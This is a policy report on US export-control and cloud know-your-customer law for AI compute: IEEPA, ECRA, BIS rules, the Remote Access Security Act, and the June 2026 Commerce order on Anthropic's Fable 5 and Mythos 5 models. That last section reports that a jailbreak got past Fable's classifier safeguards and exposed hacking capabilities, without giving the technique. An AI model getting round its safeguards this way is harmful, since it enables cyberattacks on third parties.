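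A company can also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious," meaning roughly that the agency did not give adequate reasons. In his December 2020 ruling, Nichols found that Commerce had probably failed this test too, because it had not properly considered less drastic alternatives to banning TikTok. The phone maker Xiaomi won a similar case in March 2021, when a court blocked the Pentagon from treating it as a Chinese military company. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from its list of such companies two months later.

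### Export controls face fewer legal limits

ECRA lets BIS control exports without a declared emergency or annual renewal. But the Berman Amendment, IEEPA's information exemption, still limits BIS, because ECRA forbids it to control the export of any item the exemption protects. A company could therefore argue under either statute that model weights are exempt. The limit hardly affects controls on chips, which are not informational materials. BIS's rules also exclude most published information and software, and the First Amendment applies to both BIS and OFAC.

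ECRA also exempts BIS's work under it from most of the APA. BIS does not have to ask for comments before issuing a rule, though it often does, and OFAC usually skips that step. The two agencies differ more in court, because ECRA's exemption also covers the APA's provisions on judicial review, including the test that helped TikTok and Xiaomi. Alibaba would face this obstacle if it challenged BIS's listing of its subsidiary Apex, as it has promised to do. Cremean (2026), a law review article on ECRA and AI, argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions.

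A company can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under ECRA. The second claim is more promising for cloud providers, because ECRA mainly covers exports of items and BIS has said since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export.

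## Executive orders requiring cloud providers to identify foreign customers

Presidents have also issued orders under IEEPA that give powers to Commerce instead of the Treasury. One of these, from January 2021, lets Commerce require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and, in some cases, to turn them away. The order covers accounts, so it applies even though BIS regards computing power as a service. But it was aimed at hackers, and Commerce has apparently never finished the rule that would put it into effect.

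### Two orders that gave Commerce emergency powers

Executive Order 13873, issued in 2019, lets the commerce secretary block deals with technology suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs, if the deals pose an undue risk. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used it to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The department could similarly stop American companies from storing data with Alibaba Cloud. The order is poorly suited to stopping Alibaba from buying cloud services from American companies, because it targets foreign suppliers rather than foreign customers.

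Executive Order 13984, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), concerns cloud providers' foreign customers. Trump signed it on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, and based it on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. O'Brien (2021), the national security adviser, said it closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole." Hackers could rent American servers, launch attacks from them and move to new ones before investigators caught up. Many rented through foreign resellers, which might not record their customers' identities.

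In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI added two duties for cloud providers. They would have to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models and make their foreign resellers identify customers too.

In January 2024, Commerce proposed one rule to implement both orders, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). BIS wrote the rule because it had taken over Commerce's program on foreign technology in 2022, but the rule would not be part of the EAR, and violations would carry IEEPA's penalties. The maximum civil fine is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For a rental as large as Datasection's in Osaka, the fine could exceed $800 million.

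### The customer identification program

The proposal defined IaaS as processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. The definition covers virtual machines, bare metal servers and free trials, so it includes GPU rentals.

Every American provider would have to run a customer identification program, a form of know-your-customer check (KYC). From a foreign company, the provider would collect:

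- its name, address and country of incorporation, and the places where it will use the service;
- its means of payment, email address and phone number;
- the internet address, date and time of each login;
- the names of its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25 percent of it or exercise "substantial control" over it.

The provider would then check these details, using documents or other methods, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Accounts with only American owners would be exempt, but the provider would have to question all its customers to find out which were American.

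The definition of a beneficial owner has a weakness when applied to chip rentals, because it covers only individuals, whereas BIS's chip controls depend on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary of Tencent could correctly give Singapore as its country of incorporation and might have no individual owner above 25 percent. The provider would then have to decide who had "substantial control," a phrase BIS was still asking the public to help define. Asking customers where their ultimate parent is headquartered would have solved most of this problem.

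The duties would have applied only to US persons, so a Chinese company's data center in California would have had to identify its customers, while Indosat and Datasection, which are foreign and own their machines, would not. BIS said that an American provider's foreign subsidiary was not itself a US provider but could count as a foreign reseller if it resold its parent's service. American providers would have had to require identification programs from their foreign resellers and drop any reseller within 30 days if they knew that it had not fixed serious failings.

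A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification program if it ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" instead. The provider had to watch accounts for warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual activity, and respond by monitoring, suspending or closing them. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared data on threats with other companies. The exemption makes sense if the concern is hackers, whose behavior can give them away, but a deterrence program would do little about a Chinese AI company that rents chips under its own name and doesn't use them for attacks.

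### Reports on large training runs

The exemption did not cover the AI reporting duty. A provider would have 15 days to tell Commerce about a deal with a foreign person that could result in a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The definition included models that could help find software flaws, choose targets or spread disinformation.

The report would include the customer's identity and the training run's estimated number of operations, start and end dates, and chip type. It would also describe how the customer protected the model's weights and any thefts or security breaches in the previous four years. The duty to report could begin partway through a contract if a model turned out to be more capable than planned. It could also apply to an investment if an American company paid for its stake in a foreign start-up partly with cloud credits.

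The reporting duty covered customers from every foreign country, so a provider would have had to report a French laboratory as well as a Chinese one. The Commerce Department would have learned how much AI training Chinese companies were doing on American clouds, which is still largely unknown, but it would have needed another power to stop that training because the duty did not forbid it.

BIS put off setting the technical threshold. In the meantime, Executive Order 14110 used a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second.

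### What a provider can find out about a tenant

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers keep records for the government and verify what customers do. It argues that providers could establish how much computing a customer uses and for what type of workload, mostly from information they already have and without looking at customers' confidential data.

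The amount of computing is the easier of the two to estimate. A provider knows how many chips it has assigned to a customer and for how long, and it can multiply these by the chips' speed and an estimate of how fully the customer uses them. A Blackwell chip of the kind in Jakarta can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If INF Tech used its 2,304 chips at 40 percent of that speed, it would need about 500 days to reach 10^26 operations. The 36,000 chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia could do it in about a month. Metering can therefore separate a small tenant from a very large one, although the 2024 proposal would have required a provider to report either project only if a US person was supplying the service.

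Telling training from inference is less certain. In a large training run, thousands of chips usually work in step for weeks and constantly exchange data. A service that answers users' requests connects to many outside computers, and its traffic rises and falls during the day. A provider can often see these patterns without reading the customer's files. But the patterns have become less distinct, because much of today's training consists of a model generating answers for a program to grade, which looks a lot like inference. A customer can also use the same cluster for training and inference.

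Providers mostly cannot observe other facts about their customers. Eleven trade associations told Commerce in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that providers "do not readily have access" to information about customers' AI training or cybersecurity practices. In its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition asked that providers be allowed to rely on what customers certified about their models. That would be reasonable for details such as how a customer stores its weights. For the size of a training run, the provider should at least compare the certification with its own usage records. Neither certifications nor usage records can establish whether a bank or an army will use a general-purpose model.

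The effectiveness of identity and ownership checks depends on how far the provider looks beyond the company that signs the contract. A shell company can have genuine incorporation papers and still act for someone else, and a reseller may be the only party that knows who the user is. If a customer splits its work among several providers, each has a record of only its own share. An agency that received all the records could add them up if it could tell that the accounts belonged to the same customer.

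### Special measures against a person or a country

The proposal would also let the commerce secretary impose "special measures," which are bans or conditions on opening and keeping accounts with American providers. One measure would apply to a foreign person with a pattern of using American IaaS for malicious cyber activity, or of selling it to others who did. The other would apply to everyone in a foreign country if a significant number of people there obtained or sold American IaaS for that purpose.

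This part of the order most resembles a sanction. Before imposing a measure, Commerce would have to consult the Treasury and several other departments, and consider the harm to American providers and legitimate business. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. In the proposal's introduction, measures would take effect 30 days after publication, but the text of the rule gave providers at least 180 days.

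Commerce would struggle to use the measure for individuals against a company just for training AI, because the rule defines malicious cyber activity as activity that seeks to compromise or impair computers, networks or the information on them. Under the measure for countries, however, Commerce could bar every account held by someone located in China, including accounts used for AI training, if it found that enough people there were using American clouds for hacking. Such a finding would have a plausible factual basis, since American agencies regularly attribute large hacking campaigns to China.

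Such a ban would still invite a lawsuit. IEEPA's information exemption would apply, and Commerce would lack ECRA's protection from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company could argue that hacking was a pretext and that the ban's real purpose was to slow down Chinese AI. Like other location tests, the ban would also miss Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, unless Commerce treated their accounts as held on behalf of someone in China.

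### Cost, evasion and privacy

BIS estimated that the rule would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies sold IaaS. Its low estimate assumed 25 providers, and its high estimate added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though BIS thought most of them would not be affected.

Both estimates look doubtful for the largest providers. BIS assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year that needed checking, at about 20 minutes and $39 per account. At that rate, a provider that opened a million such accounts would spend $39 million a year on these checks. The estimates also left out lost sales. Small companies would have to set up entirely new compliance teams, according to Voci (2024) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

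BIS answered that providers could design checks to suit their size and risks, and that American resellers could adopt their supplier's program. It refused to exempt small providers because hackers could use them too. That reasoning is much weaker for AI chips. A rule covering only large GPU rentals would exempt almost every small web host, and 20 minutes, or even 20 hours, of checking would add a trivial cost to a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

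Another objection is that hackers would simply give false identities. The trade associations made this argument, citing a presidential advisory committee of telecommunications and technology executives that had reached the same view. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) also found the abuse-deterrence alternative more promising. The evasion argument is strong when an attacker needs a cheap server for an hour, but weaker for large chip rentals, whose contracts and deposits give the provider far more to check.

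The privacy objections had more legal force. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) argued that the AI reports would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars cloud providers from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. IEEPA lets the president demand records and reports about the transactions it covers, but the center argued that this general power could not override a specific privacy statute. It suggested that the government use subpoenas or, in intelligence cases, national security letters. These work when an investigator already suspects someone, but Commerce could not use them to routinely monitor who is training large models.

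The center thought that keeping the records would not breach the Stored Communications Act but would be inconsistent with the European Union's main privacy law, the GDPR, which often requires companies to delete personal data they are not using. It also worried that hackers would target the copies of passports and years of login data that providers would hold. It proposed that providers destroy proof of US citizenship or residence after checking it, and keep less data on foreigners for less time. Neither change would prevent a provider from identifying who is renting a large cluster.

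Industry also expected to lose foreign customers, especially in Europe, where many already worry about American access to their data. The Chamber asked Commerce to limit the checks to countries of concern or at least exempt allies. Either change would inconvenience fewer customers, but a provider can't know whether a customer in Singapore or Ireland has a Chinese parent company unless it asks. For chip rentals, it would work better to ask every large customer to name its ultimate parent company and reserve the more intrusive checks for those with ties to a country of concern.

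### An order in force without a final rule

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This removed the basis for the AI reporting duty, and with it the main conflict with the Stored Communications Act. It also removed the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers identify their customers, although Commerce could argue that the 2021 order still covers some of those customers because it mentions "sub-lessees."

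Executive Order 13984, issued in 2021, is still in force. In March 2026, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended the cyber emergency for another year and listed the order among the measures taken under it. AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes the Commerce rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which draws on a copy from March 2025. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Commerce has finished or formally withdrawn the rule. American cloud providers therefore have no general duty under the order to identify foreign customers, and Commerce has no finished procedure for imposing special measures.

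The president could restore the AI reports with a new order. The existing emergency would support reports on models that could aid cyberattacks, but reports on Chinese military AI in general would probably need a new emergency declaration. For now, Washington is trying other approaches. The November 2026 rule makes chip licenses depend partly on who a data center's customers are, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes, and a 2026 bill in Congress relies on voluntary reporting by providers.

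## The bill to bring remote access under export control law

ECRA covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. BIS could then require a license when a foreign customer uses an American chip over a network, much as it does now when the customer buys one, even though BIS does not consider a rental an export.

### What the bill would change

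The House-passed version of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access and adds the term to ECRA's provisions on policy, licensing, penalties and enforcement. The main addition lets the president "regulate the remote access of items" by foreign persons. Both users and providers could face penalties, and BIS could pursue foreign companies as well as American ones, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. If BIS wrote a rule covering the Jakarta rental, for example, Indosat would need a license to let INF Tech log in, and BIS could penalize either company for going ahead without one.

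The bill would not ban anything by itself. Using a chip over a network would count as "remote access" only after the commerce secretary determined that its use involves a serious risk. BIS would then have to write rules on which items, customers and countries need a license, and the bill sets no deadline for those rules. Commerce might not use this new power. It has had the power to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers since 2021, but has apparently never finished the rule requiring them to do so.

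The bill only requires the secretary to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, and it states that the committees do not have to approve them. Some supporters have described it as stronger than that. Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, told the House that it "demands that the administration act," according to the debate transcript in the Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

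BIS could already require licenses for Americans who knowingly help with weapons or military intelligence, and it could attach conditions to the chips it allows companies to export. Senator Dave McCormick, the Republican sponsor of the Senate version, therefore goes too far when he argues that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign adversaries train AI models on American chips remotely (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, makes the same claim. The claim is accurate for an ordinary Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

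The sponsors' broader argument, as Representative Bill Huizenga told the House, is that if China can't buy a technology, it should not be able to rent it either. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) calculates that if China rented as much computing power as reports suggested, equal to about 670,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, its supply of advanced AI computing would grow by about 60 percent. Rentals would then make up roughly three-eighths of the total, close to the Institute for Progress's estimate of a third.

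### Two House votes and a long wait in the Senate

Tan reports that the House first passed a version of the bill in 2024, in a package of China legislation, but that it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current House bill in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0, and nobody spoke against it in the floor debate on January 12, 2026. The House passed it that day 369–22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

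McCormick had introduced the Senate version in December 2025 with Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons and Republican Tom Cotton. In June 2026 both the House and Senate bills were still with the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* recorded no Senate action on either beyond referral.

Since then, the remote access bill's best chance of passing has been as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The law firm Freshfields had identified this as a possible route. In July, legislators moved to add three other export control measures to the defense bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

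Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, first publicly backed the measures on December 3, 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed. It also reports that the AI Overwatch Act now targets remote access to chips in overseas data centers as well, in language that McCormick supports. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the act, said on December 5 that McCormick's export control legislation was "baked into" the defense bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

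Neither report shows that the defense bill includes the whole Remote Access Security Act. Leaders had not released the final text when Faisal wrote on December 4, and a provision limited to overseas data centers would leave out the American ones that both versions of McCormick's and Lawler's bill cover. Lawmakers could also remove the provision. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar chip measure from that year's defense bill.

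### How the House and Senate definitions differ

The Senate version, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), would give BIS a much narrower power than the House version.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to ECRA | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Any "foreign person of concern" |
| Services | Any network connection | "Cloud infrastructure service," meaning IaaS |
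| Where the user is | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Finding by the secretary | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years |

The Commerce Control List gives the technical specifications of items that BIS considers sensitive, including advanced AI chips. Many ordinary American products are not on the list but are still subject to ECRA, so the House text would let BIS regulate remote use of them too.

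A "foreign person of concern" is the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, a company located or headquartered in one of those countries, or a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The definition therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, which a test based only on location might miss. It also includes anyone "subject to the jurisdiction" of one of these governments. It is unclear whether that phrase covers a Chinese citizen living in Paris, since governments claim some jurisdiction over their citizens abroad.

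BIS might find the Senate's risk standard difficult to apply. The text's examples of serious risks include training a model that makes biological weapons easier to build, accessing tools for offensive hacking, and running surveillance that undermines human rights. If the secretary has to find that a particular customer's use has already demonstrated such a risk, BIS could act only after the fact. If a finding about a type of chip is enough, one determination could cover every Blackwell rental. McCormick's office describes the test as whether remote access "is a risk," which fits the second reading better. Courts would probably give BIS some latitude, because ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review.

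The House text would also cover access provided through negligence, but would not lower the standard of proof for criminal liability. A provider that carelessly failed to check a customer could therefore face a civil fine without knowing who the customer was.

Both texts define remote access as access from a location other than the item's, which leaves a gap for engineers who travel. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with drives full of training data could argue that, if they worked inside the data center, they were not using the chips remotely. BIS could reply that their employer in China was the real user, but neither definition settles the point.

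### An engineer who uses hosted chip-design software

The two texts give different results for an engineer in Shanghai who designs processors with American software running on the vendor's server in Oregon. The engineer sends commands through a browser and gets the finished design back, but never receives a copy of the program. Under BIS's 2014 opinion on hosted software, the vendor has not exported any software.

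Under the House text, BIS could require a license for a foreign engineer to use a program subject to ECRA through a browser, because the browser uses a network connection. The secretary of commerce would only have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk. BIS could apply the requirement even to an engineer in Munich.

Under the Senate text, BIS could not control either engineer's access. The Munich engineer works for a German company with no ties to a country of concern. The Shanghai engineer's employer is a foreign person of concern, and the program may be on the Commerce Control List. But the vendor is supplying software as a service (SaaS), and the Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

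That limit makes sense for a bill about AI chips, but it leaves out some AI training. Platform as a service (PaaS) falls between IaaS and SaaS. The provider manages the machines and much of the software, and the customer supplies its own program or data. A Chinese company could train a model on such a platform without renting a bare server. The IAPS brief therefore recommends adding PaaS to the Senate text, including any managed service for developing, training, fine-tuning or operating an AI model. This change would bring the AI company's training under BIS's power but still leave out the Shanghai engineer's design software.

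### Objections to the bill and the replies

One objection is that the bill would let BIS regulate ordinary software. Under the House text, the secretary could in principle require licenses for a foreign hospital's scheduling program or a Canadian firm's payroll service. BIS already has similarly broad power over physical exports, but it lets companies send most products to most countries without a license. Still, the secretary would only have to find that remote access "could pose" a serious risk, which is a low standard, and a company would find it hard to challenge that judgment in court.

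IAPS wants BIS to have power over cloud computing, but it prefers the Senate's approach of covering only items on the Commerce Control List, because a broader bill would risk giving the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services." This argument is persuasive for chip rentals because advanced AI chips are already on the list, so the restriction loses almost no coverage.

IAPS also thinks that the House text, by covering SaaS, could give BIS clear authority over foreigners' access to American AI models. It does not see this as a reason to exclude SaaS altogether. If Congress wants BIS to have that power, it could set limits in the bill, which would be better than leaving officials to stretch rules written for other purposes. The question became a practical one in June 2026, when Commerce restricted two Anthropic models.

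Cloud providers would bear much of the burden. Crowell & Moring warns in an article republished on Mondaq that the bill could significantly disrupt providers that have built their compliance systems for nearly twenty years on the assumption that renting out computing power is not an export. Latham & Watkins advises providers and users to work out how the current rules apply to them and how the bill would change that. Tan expects providers to do most of the vetting, because the Government Accountability Office has found in audits that BIS is already overstretched in policing hardware. Some foreign data centers might buy fewer American chips to avoid the extra work.

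The cost would depend mostly on the rules BIS wrote. Tan suggests starting with customers on the Entity List and their affiliates, requiring an audit when a tenant uses more than a set amount of computing, and reviewing license applications only for clusters large enough to train leading models. Under such rules, a provider would not have to investigate a small foreign business that rents one server. The threat to switch suppliers is also weak for now because, according to Tan, China has a severe shortage of AI chips to export.

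American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that the bill would hinder adversaries' military and AI work but would probably also limit AI development in the United States. American providers could lose revenue that helps pay for new data centers. Under the Senate text, however, they could lose only customers linked to four countries, and there is little public evidence that Chinese companies rent much computing power inside the United States. The House text could do more harm, because a cautious provider might turn away customers from any country while waiting for BIS to say what is allowed.

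Foreign governments complain instead that license requirements for rentals would reduce the revenue of data centers in countries such as Malaysia and extend American law further over infrastructure on their soil. They have already accepted some American jurisdiction, since American chips abroad are subject to the EAR. But restricting who may log in to a server affects daily business far more than restricting where it may be shipped. The Senate text's one modest concession to these governments is a public report within a year that would include recommendations on cooperating with international partners.

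Supporters can answer the complaint that the bill is premature with Tan's point that the authority alone could give Washington bargaining power, because it could threaten to restrict cloud access without making BIS issue any rule. The threat would work only if the other side believed it, and years of inaction would make it less credible.

### The Cloud Security Act would allow voluntary reports

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, announced a much milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, on June 26, 2026. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that customers linked to adversaries are misusing their services. Providers now risk breaking the law if they volunteer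 such information, apparently because of the Stored Communications Act. Critics also cited that act in objecting to Commerce's 2024 proposal on customer identification.

The sponsors first considered a stronger bill. A draft bill in the U.S. Congress (2026), dated January 11 and apparently prepared for Gottheimer, would have made Commerce require American IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and share certain results with intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency. The June bill leaves reporting to the provider. Moolenaar nevertheless said in the announcement that the bill "will require" providers to verify who their users are, which does not match the announcement's description of it. The House bill, the U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), was introduced on June 30 and went to the Judiciary Committee.

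The act would remove an obstacle, but providers would have little reason to report a customer that pays them hundreds of millions of dollars, and they may not know enough to suspect anything. As long as renting chips to an ordinary Chinese company inside the United States remains legal, Commerce could do little with a report about one unless the report suggested weapons or military-intelligence work. The reports would be more useful if the Remote Access Security Act also became law, since BIS could then investigate whether the customer needed a license.

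### What the bill would add to the November 2026 rule

In November 2026, Commerce issued its own rule to restrict China's remote access to advanced chips (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). BIS used its existing powers to require licenses to supply chips for large rentals to Chinese companies. The bill would still give BIS several things that those powers do not.

The most important authority is over data centers in the United States, where there is no chip export for BIS to license. Under either version of the bill, BIS could require Amazon to get a license to rent Nvidia chips in Virginia to a company in Shanghai. Tencent could still avoid this requirement by forming a California subsidiary whose engineers used the Virginia chips from San Francisco. The Senate text would not apply because the engineers would be in the United States. The House text might not apply either,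 because a company incorporated in California is generally a US person, although BIS could still regulate any of its engineers who were foreign persons.

The bill would also help BIS control access to chips that foreign data centers already own. An owner that needs more American chips has a strong reason to accept BIS's conditions, but an owner with a full data center and a five-year lease has less reason to do so. With power over remote access, BIS could regulate the lease without having to find a new export, reexport or transfer of the hardware.

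A third benefit is that an explicit power over remote access would largely defeat the legal argument that BIS exceeds its authority under ECRA when it uses controls on items to regulate a service. A later administration could still withdraw the November rule and leave the new power unused.

The Senate text could weaken BIS's existing authority if Congress drafts it carelessly. A company fighting the November rule could argue that Congress, by limiting remote access controls to IaaS, to demonstrated risks and to ten years, meant to forbid BIS from going further by other means. BIS would answer that it was licensing chips, which ECRA already lets it do. Neither version of the bill states that BIS keeps its existing powers over chips used for rentals, and adding a sentence that does would prevent the dispute.

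## The June 2026 order on foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to get an export license before any foreign person used its two newest models. The department was acting as if it already had much of the power that the Remote Access Security Act would give it. Users never receive a copy of these models, but send requests over the internet to the servers that run them and get answers back. Under BIS's 2014 opinion on hosted software, that kind of use was not an export.

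### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but have different safeguards. Fable was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organizations could use it to defend their software.

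A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order on voluntary testing of the most advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the order explicitly avoided a licensing regime.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date. Under the EAR, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any company incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered a British user in London, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

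Americans in the United States could legally keep using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available, as Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### What the government and Anthropic said about the cause

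Both sides trace the order to a "jailbreak," a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers found in Fable. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

According to the government, the jailbreak gave users of Fable the full hacking abilities of Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the flaw. Fox Business reported that a senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness".

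A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials first called to ask the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said that the jailbreak technique had exposed a few simple software flaws and no ability unique to Mythos. When it later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the one attack demonstration that the jailbreak had produced. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

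Outsiders can't check who said what on the phone. Anthropic has given more evidence on the technical question, because it named the models it tested, while Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's defense works only under the first approach, so its tests would not settle the matter for everyone. Hoefer thinks there is also a serious argument for the second approach, because a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread.

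The administration may have had another motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a concern that a Chinese organization had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer notes that the report relies on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak does not explain why Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, but Chinese access to Mythos would, if the report is right.

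### How the order ended

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos without a license to the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time."

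The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

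Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security;
- to work toward a voluntary security standard for all leading developers.

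None of these commitments requires Anthropic to check its users' nationality. Fable became available again worldwide with better safeguards, but Anthropic was no more certain which users were foreign. This suggests that Commerce used a rule about foreigners mainly to settle a dispute about the model's safety.

### A license requirement for a single company

BIS usually changes what needs a license by publishing a rule, but it can also privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a license. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment, and binds only the company that receives it, so Anthropic's competitors could keep offering their models to foreigners.

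Brian Egan writes in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a broader public rule. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025. Those letters typically concerned particular customers or a particular country. Egan considers the method familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic order "unprecedented," because it covered every foreigner and models that had needed no license before.

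Writing before the letter's text was public, Egan expected it to rest on BIS's powers over weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick instead cited two provisions that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in China, Russia and certain other countries. Lutnick said there was such a risk, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

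Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this finding some factual basis. But section 744.22 concerns named countries, while the order also covered Canadians and Japanese. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account under a Canadian name.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless describes a similar argument for the government, that officials should stop the possible export first and judge the technical merits later. That is reasonable for a short emergency measure, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any capable model.

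The interim-control provision raises a procedural problem. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believe ECRA requires before the department treats something as an emerging technology. They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

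To cover foreigners inside the United States, Lutnick relied on the idea of a deemed export. If an American company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in California, the EAR treat this as an export to India. Normally the company needs a license only if sending the technology to India would require one. Lutnick's letter covered every destination, so the engineer's country made no difference.

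### Is the model or its answer an item?

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology, so Commerce has to say which of these a foreign user receives. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might be controlling: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

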